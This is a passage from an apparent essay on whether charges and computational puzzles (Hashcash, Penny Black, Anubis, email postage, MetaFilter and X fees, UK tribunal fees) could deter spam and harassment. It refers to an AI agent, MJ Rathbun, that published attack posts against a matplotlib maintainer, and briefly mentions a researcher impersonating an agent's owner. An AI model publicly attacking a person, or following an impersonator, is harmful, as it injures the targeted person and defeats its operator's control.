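Suppose a campaign needs 500 posts to succeed, each post costs $0.70 to generate, and the organiser has $1,000. Without a charge, they can afford about 1,400 posts. With a charge of $1 per post, they can afford 588, which is still enough. With a charge of $10 per post, they can afford only 93, and the campaign fails unless they find more money.

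Some organisers would pay $5,000. Shambaugh describes the attack on him as an attempt to pressure a gatekeeper of the software supply chain, and people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Someone who wanted to get malicious code into it could gain far more than $5,000 by wearing down a maintainer. Carlini and colleagues leave governments out of their economic model because governments already have the resources they need, and a posting fee would not deter them either.

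A charge also works badly against a crowd of volunteers. If a thousand people each pay $1 to post once, each spends little, but the target still faces a thousand posts. Each person decides separately whether to post, without weighing the total harm.

### Negligent operators

MJ Rathbun's operator denies ever deciding to attack anyone. If that is true, the attack had no value to them, and under the decision rule it should not have happened even without a charge. They did decide to keep the agent running, but a charge affects that decision only if it makes the whole agent too expensive.

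A small price would probably not deter an attacker. On the assumptions used earlier, an agent that wakes every half hour costs about $58 a month to run, so a $1 fee for one extra post adds less than 2%. The operator also had a reason to want frequent posts. In the statement on Shambaugh's blog, they explain that reading the posts spared them from getting messages, so they would presumably have accepted a modest fee.

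The operator may have cared about costs. In a later comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent wrote that it had received guidance to "not waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Shambaugh finds the comment confused and gives it little weight, and by the agent's own account the guidance came after the attack. The personality file that the operator released does not mention money, so a fee would have given the agent no obvious reason to hold back.

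The need to pay could matter more than the amount. If an agent has no way to pay, its operator has to step in even for a one-cent charge, and might then look at what the agent is about to publish. But an operator who tells an agent to stop asking questions might also give it a prepaid card. A $100 charge is more likely to get that operator's attention, and so is a large penalty after the event, if the operator knows about it beforehand.

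### Three conditions for an effective price

These cases suggest that the price must be unavoidable, hard to pay with stolen resources, and higher than abuse is worth but lower than legitimate use is worth.

**The price must be unavoidable.** MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own website, so no forum's posting fee would have applied. It hosted the site on GitHub Pages, which is available to free accounts. One blog post falls well within the service's limits, such as one main site per account and about ten updates an hour. A fee for commenting on matplotlib's pages would have applied only to the comment linking to the attack, and other people later shared the link for free.

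An attacker who can choose where to publish will pay a forum's fee only if posting there is worth at least that much more to them than posting on a free site. Suppose a post is worth $50 to its author on a busy forum and $40 on a free website. If the forum charges more than $10, the author will move to the website. This may still help the target if fewer people read the attack there, but raising the fee further won't affect this author.

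Email is different because the recipient's mail server can refuse any message that arrives without payment, and a spammer has no other way to reach that inbox. The target of a public attack has no such control, since the attacker only needs to reach other people. A charge for submitting code to matplotlib might have prevented the quarrel by keeping the agent away, but it would not have stopped an agent that already had a grievance from attacking publicly.

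**The price must be hard to pay with stolen resources.** If someone else pays, *t* hardly rises for the attacker. Laurie and Clayton raise this objection to charging in computation. They cite estimates that a single virus, MyDoom, infected half a million to a million computers in January 2004, and figures from one British internet provider suggest three million. A hijacked machine that only solved puzzles for a spammer would be very hard to detect.

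Stolen resources still cost money because their supply is limited. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues assume that renting a botnet costs $100 per million emails. If each email required enough computation to cut the number a machine could send to a hundredth, the rent would rise to one cent per email, more than eight times what sextortion spam earned. Such a price would protect people against bulk abuse but do little against a single post, because a person with a grudge needs only one hijacked account or stolen card. The researcher who impersonated Ash's owner needed neither, because the owner would have paid.

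**The price must be more than abuse is worth to the attacker but less than legitimate use is worth to the user.** A price of a fraction of a cent per email comes close to this for advertising spam, because almost any personal email is worth more than that to its sender. Legitimate bulk email is harder to accommodate, because at 0.15 cents per email, a volunteer mailing list that sends a million emails a year would owe $1,500.

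Harassers may value each post more than ordinary users do. Imagine a forum with 990 ordinary posts a week, each worth up to $1 to its author, and ten attacks, each worth $50 to the attacker. A $2 fee would remove all of the ordinary posts and none of the attacks. Real values would overlap more, but people who badly want to hurt someone will often pay more than people who want to answer a question or review a restaurant.

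The fee would also apply to the target's reply. The agent attacked Shambaugh in two posts, and he wrote four about the affair. If every blog post had cost $50, the operator would have paid $100 for the attack and Shambaugh $200 for his response.

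## Proof-of-work: requiring computation before a message is accepted

A proof-of-work scheme requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before the recipient's computer accepts a message. Solving the puzzle takes computation, but checking the answer takes almost none. The sender pays no money, and someone who sends a few messages a day might never notice the delay. Researchers have argued for more than thirty years about whether this could stop spam, but they have had few chances to observe it in use.

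### Dwork and Naor's proposal

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, first proposed requiring computation to send a message, after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They considered charging money but did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp.

"Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" proposes that the sender's computer evaluate a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the recipient's address. The function must take moderate effort to compute, and its answer must be easy to check. The paper gives the example of a function that takes 10 seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. Computing the function for many messages at once must not reduce the work per message, or bulk senders would have an advantage.

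One of their candidates is finding a square root modulo a large prime number *p*. Given a number *x*, the sender must find a *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. If *p* is 23 and *x* is 13, then *y* = 6 works, because 6² = 36 = 23 + 13. The recipient checks *y* with a single multiplication. For a prime of 1,024 binary digits, every method known at the time needed about a thousand multiplications or more to find *y*.

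The recipient's mail program discards a message if the puzzle answer is wrong or the stated time is far from the current time. Dwork and Naor realised that wanted bulk mail, such as conference announcements, would also require far too much computation to send. They proposed giving a central authority a secret shortcut, which it would use to compute the answers with little work in return for a fee. People could also keep a list of friends and mailing lists whose messages needed no puzzle.

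### How Hashcash works

Adam Back invented a simpler system, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing about the earlier proposal. It has no central authority and no shortcut for solving the puzzle (Back, 2002, *Hashcash*). The sender can also create the puzzle alone, which suits email because the recipient's computer may be unreachable when the sender is writing.

Hashcash uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character changes the hash unpredictably. The sender has to find a text, called a stamp, whose hash begins with a required number of zeros. Ubuntu's *hashcash* manual page gives this example:

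`1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a`

The colons separate seven fields: the version of the format (1), the required number of zero bits (24), the date (6 August 2004), the recipient ("foo", where an email address would normally go), an empty field for extensions, a random string and a counter. The random string makes it very unlikely that two senders will produce the same stamp.

To make a stamp, the sender's program does the following:

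1. It fills in every field except the counter.
2. It picks a value for the counter and hashes the whole stamp with a function called SHA-1, which produces 160 bits.
3. If the first 24 bits are not all zero, it changes the counter and hashes the stamp again.
4. When all 24 are zero, it attaches the stamp to the email.

Each bit of a hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance that the first *k* bits are all zero is (1/2)^*k*. The sender therefore needs 2^*k* tries on average, and each extra bit doubles that number. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying values one by one. The 24-bit example needs an average of 2^24, or 16,777,216, tries. According to the manual, this took an average of 25 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, so that computer made about 670,000 tries a second. At that rate, the default of 20 bits takes about 1.6 seconds on average.

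The time also varies by chance. About 37% of stamps take longer than the average, and 5% take more than three times as long, or over 75 seconds in the example.

The recipient's computer hashes the stamp once and looks for the 24 zeros. It also checks the date and the address. Each stamp is valid only for the address it names, so a spammer writing to a million addresses needs a million stamps. The computer also keeps a database of stamps it has accepted and rejects any stamp already in it. Stamps expire after 28 days by default, so the computer can delete expired entries without letting anyone use a stamp twice.

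Senders can make stamps in advance, however. Back points out that an attacker could overload a service by spending a year computing stamps that are all valid on the same day. He suggests including an unpredictable public value in the stamps, such as the week's winning lottery numbers, so that nobody can start early.

### How difficult the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton tried to find a puzzle difficulty that would stop spam without stopping ordinary email. This is possible only if legitimate users need to send fewer messages than abusers must send for the abuse to be worthwhile. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed recipients would exempt from the puzzle.

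Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and they added 25 cents for electricity and up to 25 cents for the internet connection, for a total of up to $1. A spammer with a hundred machines would also want about $100 a day in wages, so each machine has to earn $2 a day. Spammers were then charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if puzzles disrupted the market. At 0.1 cents per email, a machine earns $2 by sending 2,000 emails. To prevent a profit, each puzzle must therefore take at least 43.2 seconds, which is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 2,000.

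The limit of 2,000 emails is 33 times the average user's 60. But spammers would choose fast machines, while other people would use whatever they had. A puzzle that takes 10 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer of the period. Dwork, Naor and Andrew Goldberg reduced this difference with puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* reports one that is only about four times slower on a 233 MHz set-top box than on a 3.06 GHz workstation. A machine four times slower could still send about eight times as many emails as the average user does.

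This result depends heavily on what spam earns. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about 0.0004 cents per email, which at $1 per machine per day would have paid for a third of a second of computing and left a headroom of about 1,000. Sextortion spam earned about 0.11 cents per email after costs, which would have paid for 95 seconds and left a headroom of about 4. A puzzle could easily have made the least profitable spam unprofitable if the spammers had been buying their own computers.

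Storm's owners were using other people's computers, so Laurie and Clayton's second calculation is closer to what happened. In it, they assume that spammers control a million hijacked machines and calculate how hard the puzzle must be to keep spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so spammers could send 250 million, or 250 per machine. Each puzzle would have to take 86,400 ÷ 250 = 346 seconds, almost six minutes. The average legitimate user sends 60 emails a day, so the headroom is 250 ÷ 60, or about 4. This doesn't need to be divided by four again, because hijacked machines are a mixture of fast and slow ones. A target of 0.1% would allow each machine 25 emails a day, fewer than the average legitimate user sends.

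These headrooms compare spammers with an average user, and many users send far more than the average. To see how many, Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. They left out one customer whom a spammer was exploiting, four with viruses and 145 whose faulty settings made emails loop. Of the rest, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails that day, but a few sent hundreds.

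| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Headroom | 8 | about 4 |
| Legitimate senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Emails allowed per machine per hour | 83 | 11 |
| Legitimate senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machines run all day, while many people switch on a computer shortly before they write. The puzzles would delay these people but not block them. At 346 seconds per puzzle, someone with 15 emails to send would wait 86 minutes. The daily figures are a more serious problem, because someone who sends 300 emails every day would need almost 29 hours of computing a day. Some of these heavy senders were probably running mailing lists that recipients could exempt, but others would have been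 businesses writing to their customers. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a scheme requiring the same puzzle for every email was not viable.

### Whether hijacked computers defeat the scheme

Dwork, by then at Microsoft, and her colleague Ted Wobber had already answered the objection about hijacked machines. They told Seltzer (2004), in *Can Computational Problems Stamp Out Spam?*, that the puzzles would slow these computers down, so their owners would notice and protect them. They also argued that each hijacked machine could send far less spam than before.

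The claim that owners would notice is weak. As Laurie and Clayton point out, the spammer's software can run the puzzles at low priority, so that they use the processor only when it would otherwise be idle. Volunteers' computers already ran SETI@home this way, a project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life.

The claim about volume is better supported. A 10-second puzzle limits a machine to 8,640 emails a day, so a million machines could send 8.6 billion spam emails a day. Laurie and Clayton estimated 47 billion a day for June 2004. The limit would therefore cut spam by more than 80%, but still leave about one spam email for every three legitimate ones.

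Dwork may have come to share the pessimistic view. In *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* (CircleID, 2006), the consultant John Levine recalls her agreeing at a conference a couple of years earlier that hijacked machines made proof-of-work unusable.

Changing the type of puzzle does not help much. Some researchers suggested puzzles that an attacker cannot divide among several machines. Back replied that every hijacked machine has its own processor and network address, so it can solve a whole puzzle and connect as a legitimate user would.

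### Harder puzzles for suspicious senders

*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) accepted that a single puzzle for everyone would fail and proposed two. A trusted sender solves a 10-second puzzle for each email, and a suspect sender solves a 350-second one. New senders start as suspects, because an email security company had found that more than 95% of the email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. After enough good behaviour they get the 10-second puzzle, but whenever a spam filter flags one of their emails, each of the next 14 requires the 350-second puzzle.

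Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. Spammers needed about 349 seconds per email on average, and legitimate users needed about 52.

A short calculation gives nearly the same result for legitimate users. The filter wrongly flags one of their emails in every hundred, so a typical cycle is 100 emails at 10 seconds, ending with the false alarm, and then 14 emails at 350 seconds:

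(100 × 10 + 14 × 350) ÷ 114 = 5,900 ÷ 114 ≈ 52 seconds

This ignores false alarms during the punishment, which would raise the average by two or three seconds in the long run. A spammer almost always has to compute for the full 350 seconds, because the filter would have to miss 14 spam emails in a row before the easy puzzle came back. Newcomers fare worse than average. If they have to prove themselves over 14 emails, those emails take 82 minutes of computing.

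The scheme works even if the filter misses a lot of spam. With puzzles of 370 and 20 seconds and a punishment of ten emails, Liu and Camp found that spammers would still spend 348 seconds per email if the filter caught only 60% of spam. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate emails, about half of a legitimate user's emails would fall within 14 of a false alarm, and under the original settings that user would spend an average of about 184 seconds per email. Liu and Camp think legitimate users can bear at most about 50 seconds.

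So the scheme needs a filter that can already tell spam from legitimate email, and a filter that good would achieve most of the benefit by itself. If mail companies simply deleted whatever it flagged, 470 million of the 47 billion daily spam emails would get through. That is 1.9% of the volume of legitimate email, not far from the 1% that would otherwise require a 346-second puzzle for everybody. (The error rates were filter companies' own claims. In independent tests that Laurie and Clayton cite, the best filters left spam at 6% of legitimate email.)

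A puzzle still lets a flagged sender get the message through, whereas deleting everything the filter flagged would destroy 250 million legitimate emails a day. *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2007) builds on this idea with a simpler scheme that keeps no reputation records. The recipient's mail server requires an hour of computing for any email that its filter flags. If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, legitimate senders need an average of 3.6 seconds of computing per email and spammers need almost an hour.

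That thousand-to-one advantage comes entirely from the filter, and it falls to about twenty to one if the filter is 95% accurate. Gardner-Stephen also expects the scheme to limit ten million hijacked machines to 24 million spam emails a day, but at 24 emails per machine the total would be 240 million.

Levine objected that spammers would adapt to Liu and Camp's idea. He argued that they probably had many hijacked machines in reserve, and could check which ones had good reputations and send from those. How much this would help them depends on how quickly the filter's verdicts affect a machine's reputation. If the first spam counted against the machine immediately, the spammer could send only one email with a 10-second puzzle. If the verdict took an hour, the machine could send 360. Its owner, who had done nothing wrong, would then face the six-minute puzzles. Levine also asked why anyone would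 bother with puzzles if email still needed all the other kinds of filtering and limits.

### What became of proof-of-work for email

Microsoft studied the idea in a research project called Penny Black, after the British postage stamp. Dwork described it in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Wants Spammers to Pay a Price* (2004) as a way to burden the sender of an email, in this case with about 10 seconds of computing. Only strangers would have to do the computation, because recipients could exempt people they knew. Sending a million emails to strangers would take one processor 116 days. At Laurie and Clayton's $1 a day, that would cost $116, about thirty times what a million pharmacy emails earned but only a tenth of what a million sextortion emails did.

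Seltzer thought the design was clever but doubted that anyone would adopt it, since it required changes to mail programs everywhere. Microsoft did put a version into Outlook 2007 and turned it on by default. Microsoft's help text, which a blog later reposted as *How Outlook E-mail Postmarking helps reduce spam* (2017), calls the stamps "postmarks". Outlook ran a junk filter on each outgoing email and added a postmark only if the email looked like spam, so most ordinary messages went out without one.

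The postmarks were also optional. According to Microsoft's *How to Enable or Disable Outlook E-Mail Postmark Validation*, the company's mail server software considered a valid postmark when scoring an email for spam, but a missing or invalid one did not change the score. This helped legitimate senders whose emails looked like spam, but spammers could ignore the system and be no worse off than before.

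Microsoft could hardly have made the postmarks compulsory. A company that refused email without them would have lost messages from everyone who used a different program, and the makers of other programs had little reason to add postmarks that few recipients checked. Liu and Camp acknowledge that their model assumes everybody adopts the scheme at once, which they call extremely rare in the real world.

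Microsoft dropped the feature from the next version, and its *Discontinued features and modified functionality in Outlook 2010* gives no reason. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, gave emails credit for valid Hashcash stamps for longer, but its developers removed the feature in 2019. Nobody seems to have tried a compulsory scheme on a large email network, so the case against one rests on calculations like Laurie and Clayton's and on the difficulty of getting everyone to join.

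### Anubis and AI scrapers

Websites avoid this problem because an owner can require every visitor to solve a puzzle without anyone else having to join. Since 2025, many sites have used a program called Anubis to do this and keep out scrapers, which are programs that download pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI models. The visitor's browser solves a puzzle like Hashcash's, and the site then gives the browser a token that normally lets it in for a week.

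In *Anubis* (2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated what this costs a scraper. The standard puzzle requires a hash that begins with four hexadecimal zeros (16 zero bits), which takes 65,536 tries on average. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in for the number of sites running it. The smallest server that Google rents out, which is free for light use, made about two million tries a second. It could earn a week's access to all 11,508 sites in about six minutes, at almost no cost.

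By contrast, the puzzle can be a nuisance for people with old or weak devices, and Ormandy notes that Anubis's forums are full of their complaints. The memory-based puzzles were supposed to reduce this problem.

One objection to this calculation is that it assumes only one token per site. Big scrapers spread their requests over many network addresses so that no single address attracts attention. If each address needs its own token, the scraper has to solve many more puzzles.

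An administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux, reported in 2026 under the account name Ryabitsev-Prime that bots were solving Anubis puzzles at difficulty 5 (five hexadecimal zeros, or 20 bits) and still making about seven million requests a day. A puzzle of that difficulty takes half a second on Ormandy's server. Even if each of those requests had needed its own token, the scrapers would have used about 40 machine-days of computing each day. At $1 per machine-day, that is $40 a day, or 0.0006 cents per page. The objection is correct that the cost is more than zero, but $40 a day would not deter a company that is training AI models.

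Anubis may still be doing some good. Ryabitsev-Prime estimates that the site weeds out about 45% of all requests by using Anubis and by checking requests for combinations that a human would be unlikely to ask for. The post does not separate the two, so Anubis's own share is unknown. The requests it does stop probably come from simple scrapers that never attempt the puzzle, because half a second of computing is too little to deter a scraper that can solve it. If so, Anubis works more by testing how sophisticated a visitor's software is than by the amount of computation it requires.

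The bots that remain take up around 30% of the site's processing capacity. The count of seven million is a guess, because these bots look and behave like ordinary browsers. Some commenters on the post blame hacked home computers and televisions that relay the scrapers' requests. They offer no proof, but if they are right, the scrapers are using hacked machines much as spammers did.

### The price of a puzzle compared with the price of an attack

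We can also use Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 per machine-day to estimate what these puzzles would add to the cost of an attack by an AI agent. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, the model and its web searches cost $0.70.

| Puzzle | Time | Cost | Share of $0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anubis at difficulty 5 | 0.5 seconds | 0.0006 cents | 0.0008% |
| Penny Black | 10 seconds | 0.012 cents | 0.02% |
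| Laurie and Clayton, bought computers | 43.2 seconds | 0.05 cents | 0.07% |
| Laurie and Clayton, hijacked computers | 346 seconds | 0.4 cents | 0.6% |
| Gardner-Stephen, suspected spam only | 1 hour | 4.2 cents | 6% |

These costs may be overestimates, because the price is from 2004 and a small rented server can now cost less than $1 a day. The 346-second puzzle adds less than half a cent to the cost of the attack, even though it was already too hard for many legitimate senders. It would be a larger share of the cost in the cheap case, where the model costs only $0.0075, but the total would still be little more than a cent.

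The delay would not hinder an agent much either. One that wakes every half hour, as MJ Rathbun could, can solve a six-minute puzzle before it next wakes. A person waiting to post a reply is more likely to lose patience. For a campaign of 500 posts, the puzzles would take one computer two days and cost $2, on top of $350 for generating the posts. The two days would slow the campaign, unless the organiser used more computers or solved the puzzles in advance.

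At $1 per computer per day, a puzzle would have to keep one computer busy for 48 days to impose the $48.30 charge needed to deter someone with a grudge. The target would need another 48 days to post a reply, while an attacker with a thousand hijacked computers could split the work among them and finish in about 70 minutes.

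## Posting fees: charging money to send or publish

A posting fee is a nonrefundable payment to send or publish a message. Unlike a computational puzzle, it can impose a large cost within seconds. Someone also receives the money, whereas the computing spent on a puzzle is wasted.

### Electronic postage

Electronic postage is a fee for sending email. In a version that the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton describes, the sender attaches a digital stamp to each email. The recipient's mail program accepts email from strangers only if it has a stamp, and tells those who didn't attach one how to get one. The recipient can then cash the stamp at their bank for perhaps 32 cents. Templeton expects recipients to do this only when the email is junk, so the stamp works more like a refundable deposit. Under ordinary electronic postage, the recipient or their mail company would cash every stamp.

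As with Hashcash, someone has to check that each stamp has not been used before. Here the stamp issuer does the checking, so it has to answer a query about every email.

Laurie and Clayton worked out the total bill in 2004. People were sending 57 billion emails a day, and 44% of them were not spam. At one cent each, the legitimate emails alone would have cost:

57 billion × 0.44 × 365 × $0.01 ≈ $91 billion a year

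That is about $178 for each of the 513 million people then using the internet. The two remark that phone companies would love such a scheme, but question whether anyone else would.

A lower price would have been enough. The most profitable spam cited advertised playing cards about Iraq and earned half a cent per email on its best days. Spam for printer ink earned at most 0.12 cents per email, so postage of that amount would have wiped out the ink sellers' profit. It would have cost the average user about $21 a year.

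### Why email postage never spread

The consultant John Levine, who also criticised proof-of-work, spent years arguing that postage could not work. In a thread archived as *Re: the e-postage argument* (2004), he names transaction costs, settlements (moving the money between everyone involved) and identity as the three main problems. He adds that no postage scheme in history has existed to deter use rather than to pay for delivery. Another participant replies that free paper postage would surely increase the volume of mail. This is a fair answer, since a price can reduce use whatever its purpose, but it does not solve the three problems.

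Transaction costs were a serious obstacle. Even without spam, the system would have had to check about 290,000 stamps a second. Card companies typically take a fixed fee of about 30 cents per payment, so nobody could have bought one-cent stamps one at a time. Prepaid credit avoids that fee, but thousands of mail companies would still have had to settle accounts with one another.

Adoption was as hard as it was for proof-of-work, because stamps were useful only if almost everyone used them.

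Mailing lists were another difficulty. At one cent per recipient, a daily message to 10,000 subscribers would cost $36,500 a year, unless each subscriber exempted the list.

Finally, spammers could have stolen other people's postage. Levine (2009) argued that they could do this through the same hijacked machines that gave them free computation, and so disagreed with people who thought money would resist botnets better than computation does. Laurie and Clayton estimated that a hijacked machine might send 32,000 spam emails a day, which at one cent each would cost its owner $320. An owner with only $5 of prepaid credit would lose at most $5. The machine could then send only 500 emails, and the thief would gain more by stealing the $5 directly.

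Cryptocurrencies did not change Levine's mind. He wrote in *why IPv6 isn't ready for prime time, SMTP edition* (2014) that nothing important had changed in ten years, and added that he had heard of Bitcoins.

### Goodmail's paid email

The company Goodmail sold something like postage. Its CertifiedEmail service began in May 2006, according to *Goodmail, One Year Later* (Seltzer, 2007). Senders who met its standards could pay for each email to bypass the usual spam filters at AOL, then a major email provider. According to Multichannel Merchant, Goodmail supplied a unique cryptographic token for every message, which AOL checked on arrival. AOL then showed the email's images and links, which it blocked in most bulk email.

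Goodmail's chief executive, Richard Gingras, put the price at about a quarter of a cent per email. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that companies were charged a quarter of a cent to one cent, and charities a twenty-fifth of a cent after a free first year. Levine estimated on his blog, *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, that getting started cost about another $10,000. Yahoo also signed up, but ClickZ's *Goodmail* reported that Yahoo planned to use the service only for transactional messages.

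The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected strongly. It warned that people who did not pay would find it increasingly hard to get their email through, and that the fees would add up for non-commercial mailing lists such as those of local bowling leagues. AOL assured Levine that it would keep its free whitelist for well-behaved bulk senders.

Like Outlook's postmarks, Goodmail was optional, so it could not have made spam unprofitable. According to Datamation's *How Good is Goodmail, Really?*, besides charging senders, Goodmail would warn and eventually expel them if more than 2.2 in every 1,000 recipients reported their email as spam.

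Goodmail shut down in February 2011. *Goodmail alternatives* (laura, 2011) pointed Goodmail's customers to Return Path, a competitor whose certification Yahoo, Hotmail and Comcast accepted.

### One-time entry fees

A website that controls its accounts can charge for posting without anyone else's cooperation. An early example was Community Memory, a public message system in Berkeley that charged 25 cents to post an opinion and a dollar to start a new forum. *Deliberate Barriers to User Participation on MetaFilter* (Pileggi, Morrison and Bruckman) cites a finding that these fees eliminated many trivial or rude messages.

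Their own study is about MetaFilter, a discussion site that Matt Haughey founded in 1999. Haughey had been limiting new accounts because he could not moderate a fast-growing site alone, and he saw someone sell an invitation for $100. In November 2004 he opened registration to anyone who paid a one-time $5 fee. Reading the site is still free. He describes the fee as "mostly a disincentive for spammers and jerks of the internet".

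About 62,000 people had paid MetaFilter's fee by 2014, according to *On the Future of MetaFilter*. The fee was still in force in September 2021, when a member replying to *MeFi Site Update* (loup, 2021) asked for waivers to offer to friends.

Members whom Pileggi and colleagues interviewed believe the fee keeps out trolls and spambots. But the study did not measure behaviour before and after the fee, and most of its participants had chosen to pay. Good behaviour on the site could also be due to its human moderators, or to its requirement that new members wait a week and write three comments before starting a discussion on the front page.

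The reasons members gave for joining are less reassuring. The third most common was a need to respond to a particular post, and one person paid after seeing "something so horrible that I had to make my disgust known". Someone with a grudge would feel the same urgency, though this person's comment may have been reasonable.

X, formerly Twitter, tried a smaller fee in October 2023. According to X's *Not A Bot* (2023), people opening accounts on its website in New Zealand and the Philippines had to verify a phone number and pay $1 a year to post, like or reply. Those who did not pay could still read posts and follow accounts. X told Fortune (2023) that the fee was "not a profit driver". The Conversation explains that charging only on the website made sense because people who run bots need many logins on one machine, which browser windows allow and the mobile app does not. X promised to share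 results soon but seems never to have done so.

An entry fee costs the most per message for people who soon lose their accounts. A MetaFilter member who pays the $5 fee and writes 1,000 comments has paid half a cent for each, while a spammer whom the moderators ban after ten has paid 50 cents for each. The difference depends on the moderators recognising abuse.

Such a fee can also affect a coordinated campaign. The organiser from the earlier example has $1,000 and needs 500 posts that cost $0.70 each to generate. If every post must come from a different account, X's fee brings the total to $850, which is within budget, but MetaFilter's brings it to $2,850. Someone with a grudge needs only one account, so they would pay MetaFilter's $5 once for an attack that may be worth $50 to them.

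### Prices set by the recipient

Since March 2025, the messaging service Telegram has let users charge strangers to message them. Telegram's *Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More* explains that the recipient sets a price in Stars, the service's own currency. Contacts pay nothing, and the recipient can exempt other people or refund a message with one tap. Groups can charge for messages too.

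The sender's app submits the number of Stars the sender agrees to pay. If that is less than the price, Telegram rejects the message and returns the correct price, according to its developer documentation, which still describes the feature. Telegram takes a commission, which Obozrevatel (2025) put at 15% shortly before the launch. Recipients can withdraw their earnings after 21 days.

This avoids most of the problems with email postage, because one company runs the accounts, holds the balances and delivers the messages. It also compensates the recipient for their time. If that time is worth a dollar a minute and an unwanted message takes two minutes, a payment of a little over $2 makes up for it. A person with a grudge may particularly dislike paying the target, so the fee could deter them more than an equal payment to a company would.

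Telegram seems to have published nothing about how the feature affects spam or harassment. The feature protects only an inbox, so it would not help someone attacked in a public post. Charging for private messages also requires a Premium subscription, so the target has to pay for the protection.

### Fees on extra submissions

Academic conferences are also short of people's time because volunteers review the papers. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a fee of $100 per submission for the 2026 joint meeting of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and its European counterpart. The organisers waive the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on any other submission.

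A researcher who submits one paper usually pays nothing, but submitting a second brings the total to $200, because both papers lose the waiver. A student with only one paper also has to pay if it is co-written with a professor who has submitted others. The proceeds support the reviewers, partly through conference registration discounts for those who review well. The organisers promised to assess the results, but no figures seem to be public yet.

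On a forum, a similar rule would favour a target who writes one reply over an agent that posts every day. But the conference can count submissions per person because researchers want credit for their papers and have to use their real names. An attacker doesn't want credit and could publish one free post from each of 500 accounts.

### What tribunal fees did to weak and strong claims

None of these trials shows which users a fee drives away. Much better evidence comes from the United Kingdom, which charged people to bring cases to employment tribunals from July 2013 to July 2017. These courts hear workers' claims against employers, and had been free to use until then. The fees came to £390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for others, such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. The government said one of its aims was to deter claims without merit.

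*Vexatious Claims*, by Adams and Prassl, reports that claims fell by 73% from one quarter to the next and were still about that low in 2015. The government had expected at least 31,863 single claims a year, but received 16,420 in 2014/15. A minister said the fall showed that tens of thousands of dishonest workers had been making bogus claims. The economist Len Shackleton gave the policy "at least two and a half cheers" because it seemed to have worked as intended.

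When a fee reduces the number of claims, the missing ones may have been strong. Adams and Prassl found that low-value claims had almost disappeared, and that people expecting small awards were more likely to be put off even when their claims were equally strong. The decision rule explains why. The median award for unpaid wages was about £600, and employers paid only 56% of such awards in full. If the other claimants got nothing, even a worker who was certain to win could expect only £336 on average, less than the £390 fee. That figure is somewhat low, because some claimants received part of the money and a tribunal could order the employer to refund the fee. The median award for unfair dismissal was £5,016, so if the employer paid, even a fairly weak claim was worth the £1,200 fee, as long as its chance of winning was above 24%.

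My Barrister's *Success rate at employment tribunals declines* reports that the success rate fell from 11% in 2012/13 to about 6% in late 2015. It should have risen if the fees had mainly removed weak claims. But the rate also depends on how many cases settle and on the mix of claims, so this is not conclusive either. According to Eurofound, the charity Citizens Advice examined 182 cases in 2014 and found that four in five had at least an even chance of success, and that fees or other costs deterred people in more than half. These people had sought the charity's help, so they may not be typical.

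Adams and Prassl also argue that the fees failed to deter vexatious litigants. This may be because such people sue partly to cause trouble, which is worth something to them whatever the tribunal awards.

The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in July 2017, holding in *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* that they prevented access to justice. It ruled that a fee is not affordable if a low- or middle-income household has to give up an acceptable standard of living to pay it, and that even an affordable fee prevents access if it makes a small claim irrational to bring. The higher fees also discriminated indirectly against women, who brought a larger share of the claims they applied to. The government had not shown that a less intrusive measure would have failed.

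Ministers later considered a flat £55 fee, but the justice secretary, David Lammy, ruled it out in October 2025, as HR Grapevine's *'A basic right'* (2025) reports.

The legal reasoning does not apply to a private forum, which does not owe anyone access to justice, but the economic effect probably still applies. A fee drives away the people who gain least from taking part, whether or not they have a good case, and harassers may not be among them.

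### Agents that can pay

X now charges programs that connect to it directly 1.5 cents per post, or 20 cents if the post contains a link. AI agents that use X's official connector pay these prices from the operator's prepaid credit, according to OpenTweet's *X API Pay-Per-Use*, a vendor's guide. These fees replaced an entry-level plan with a flat price of $200, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), so anyone who posts only a little now pays much less.

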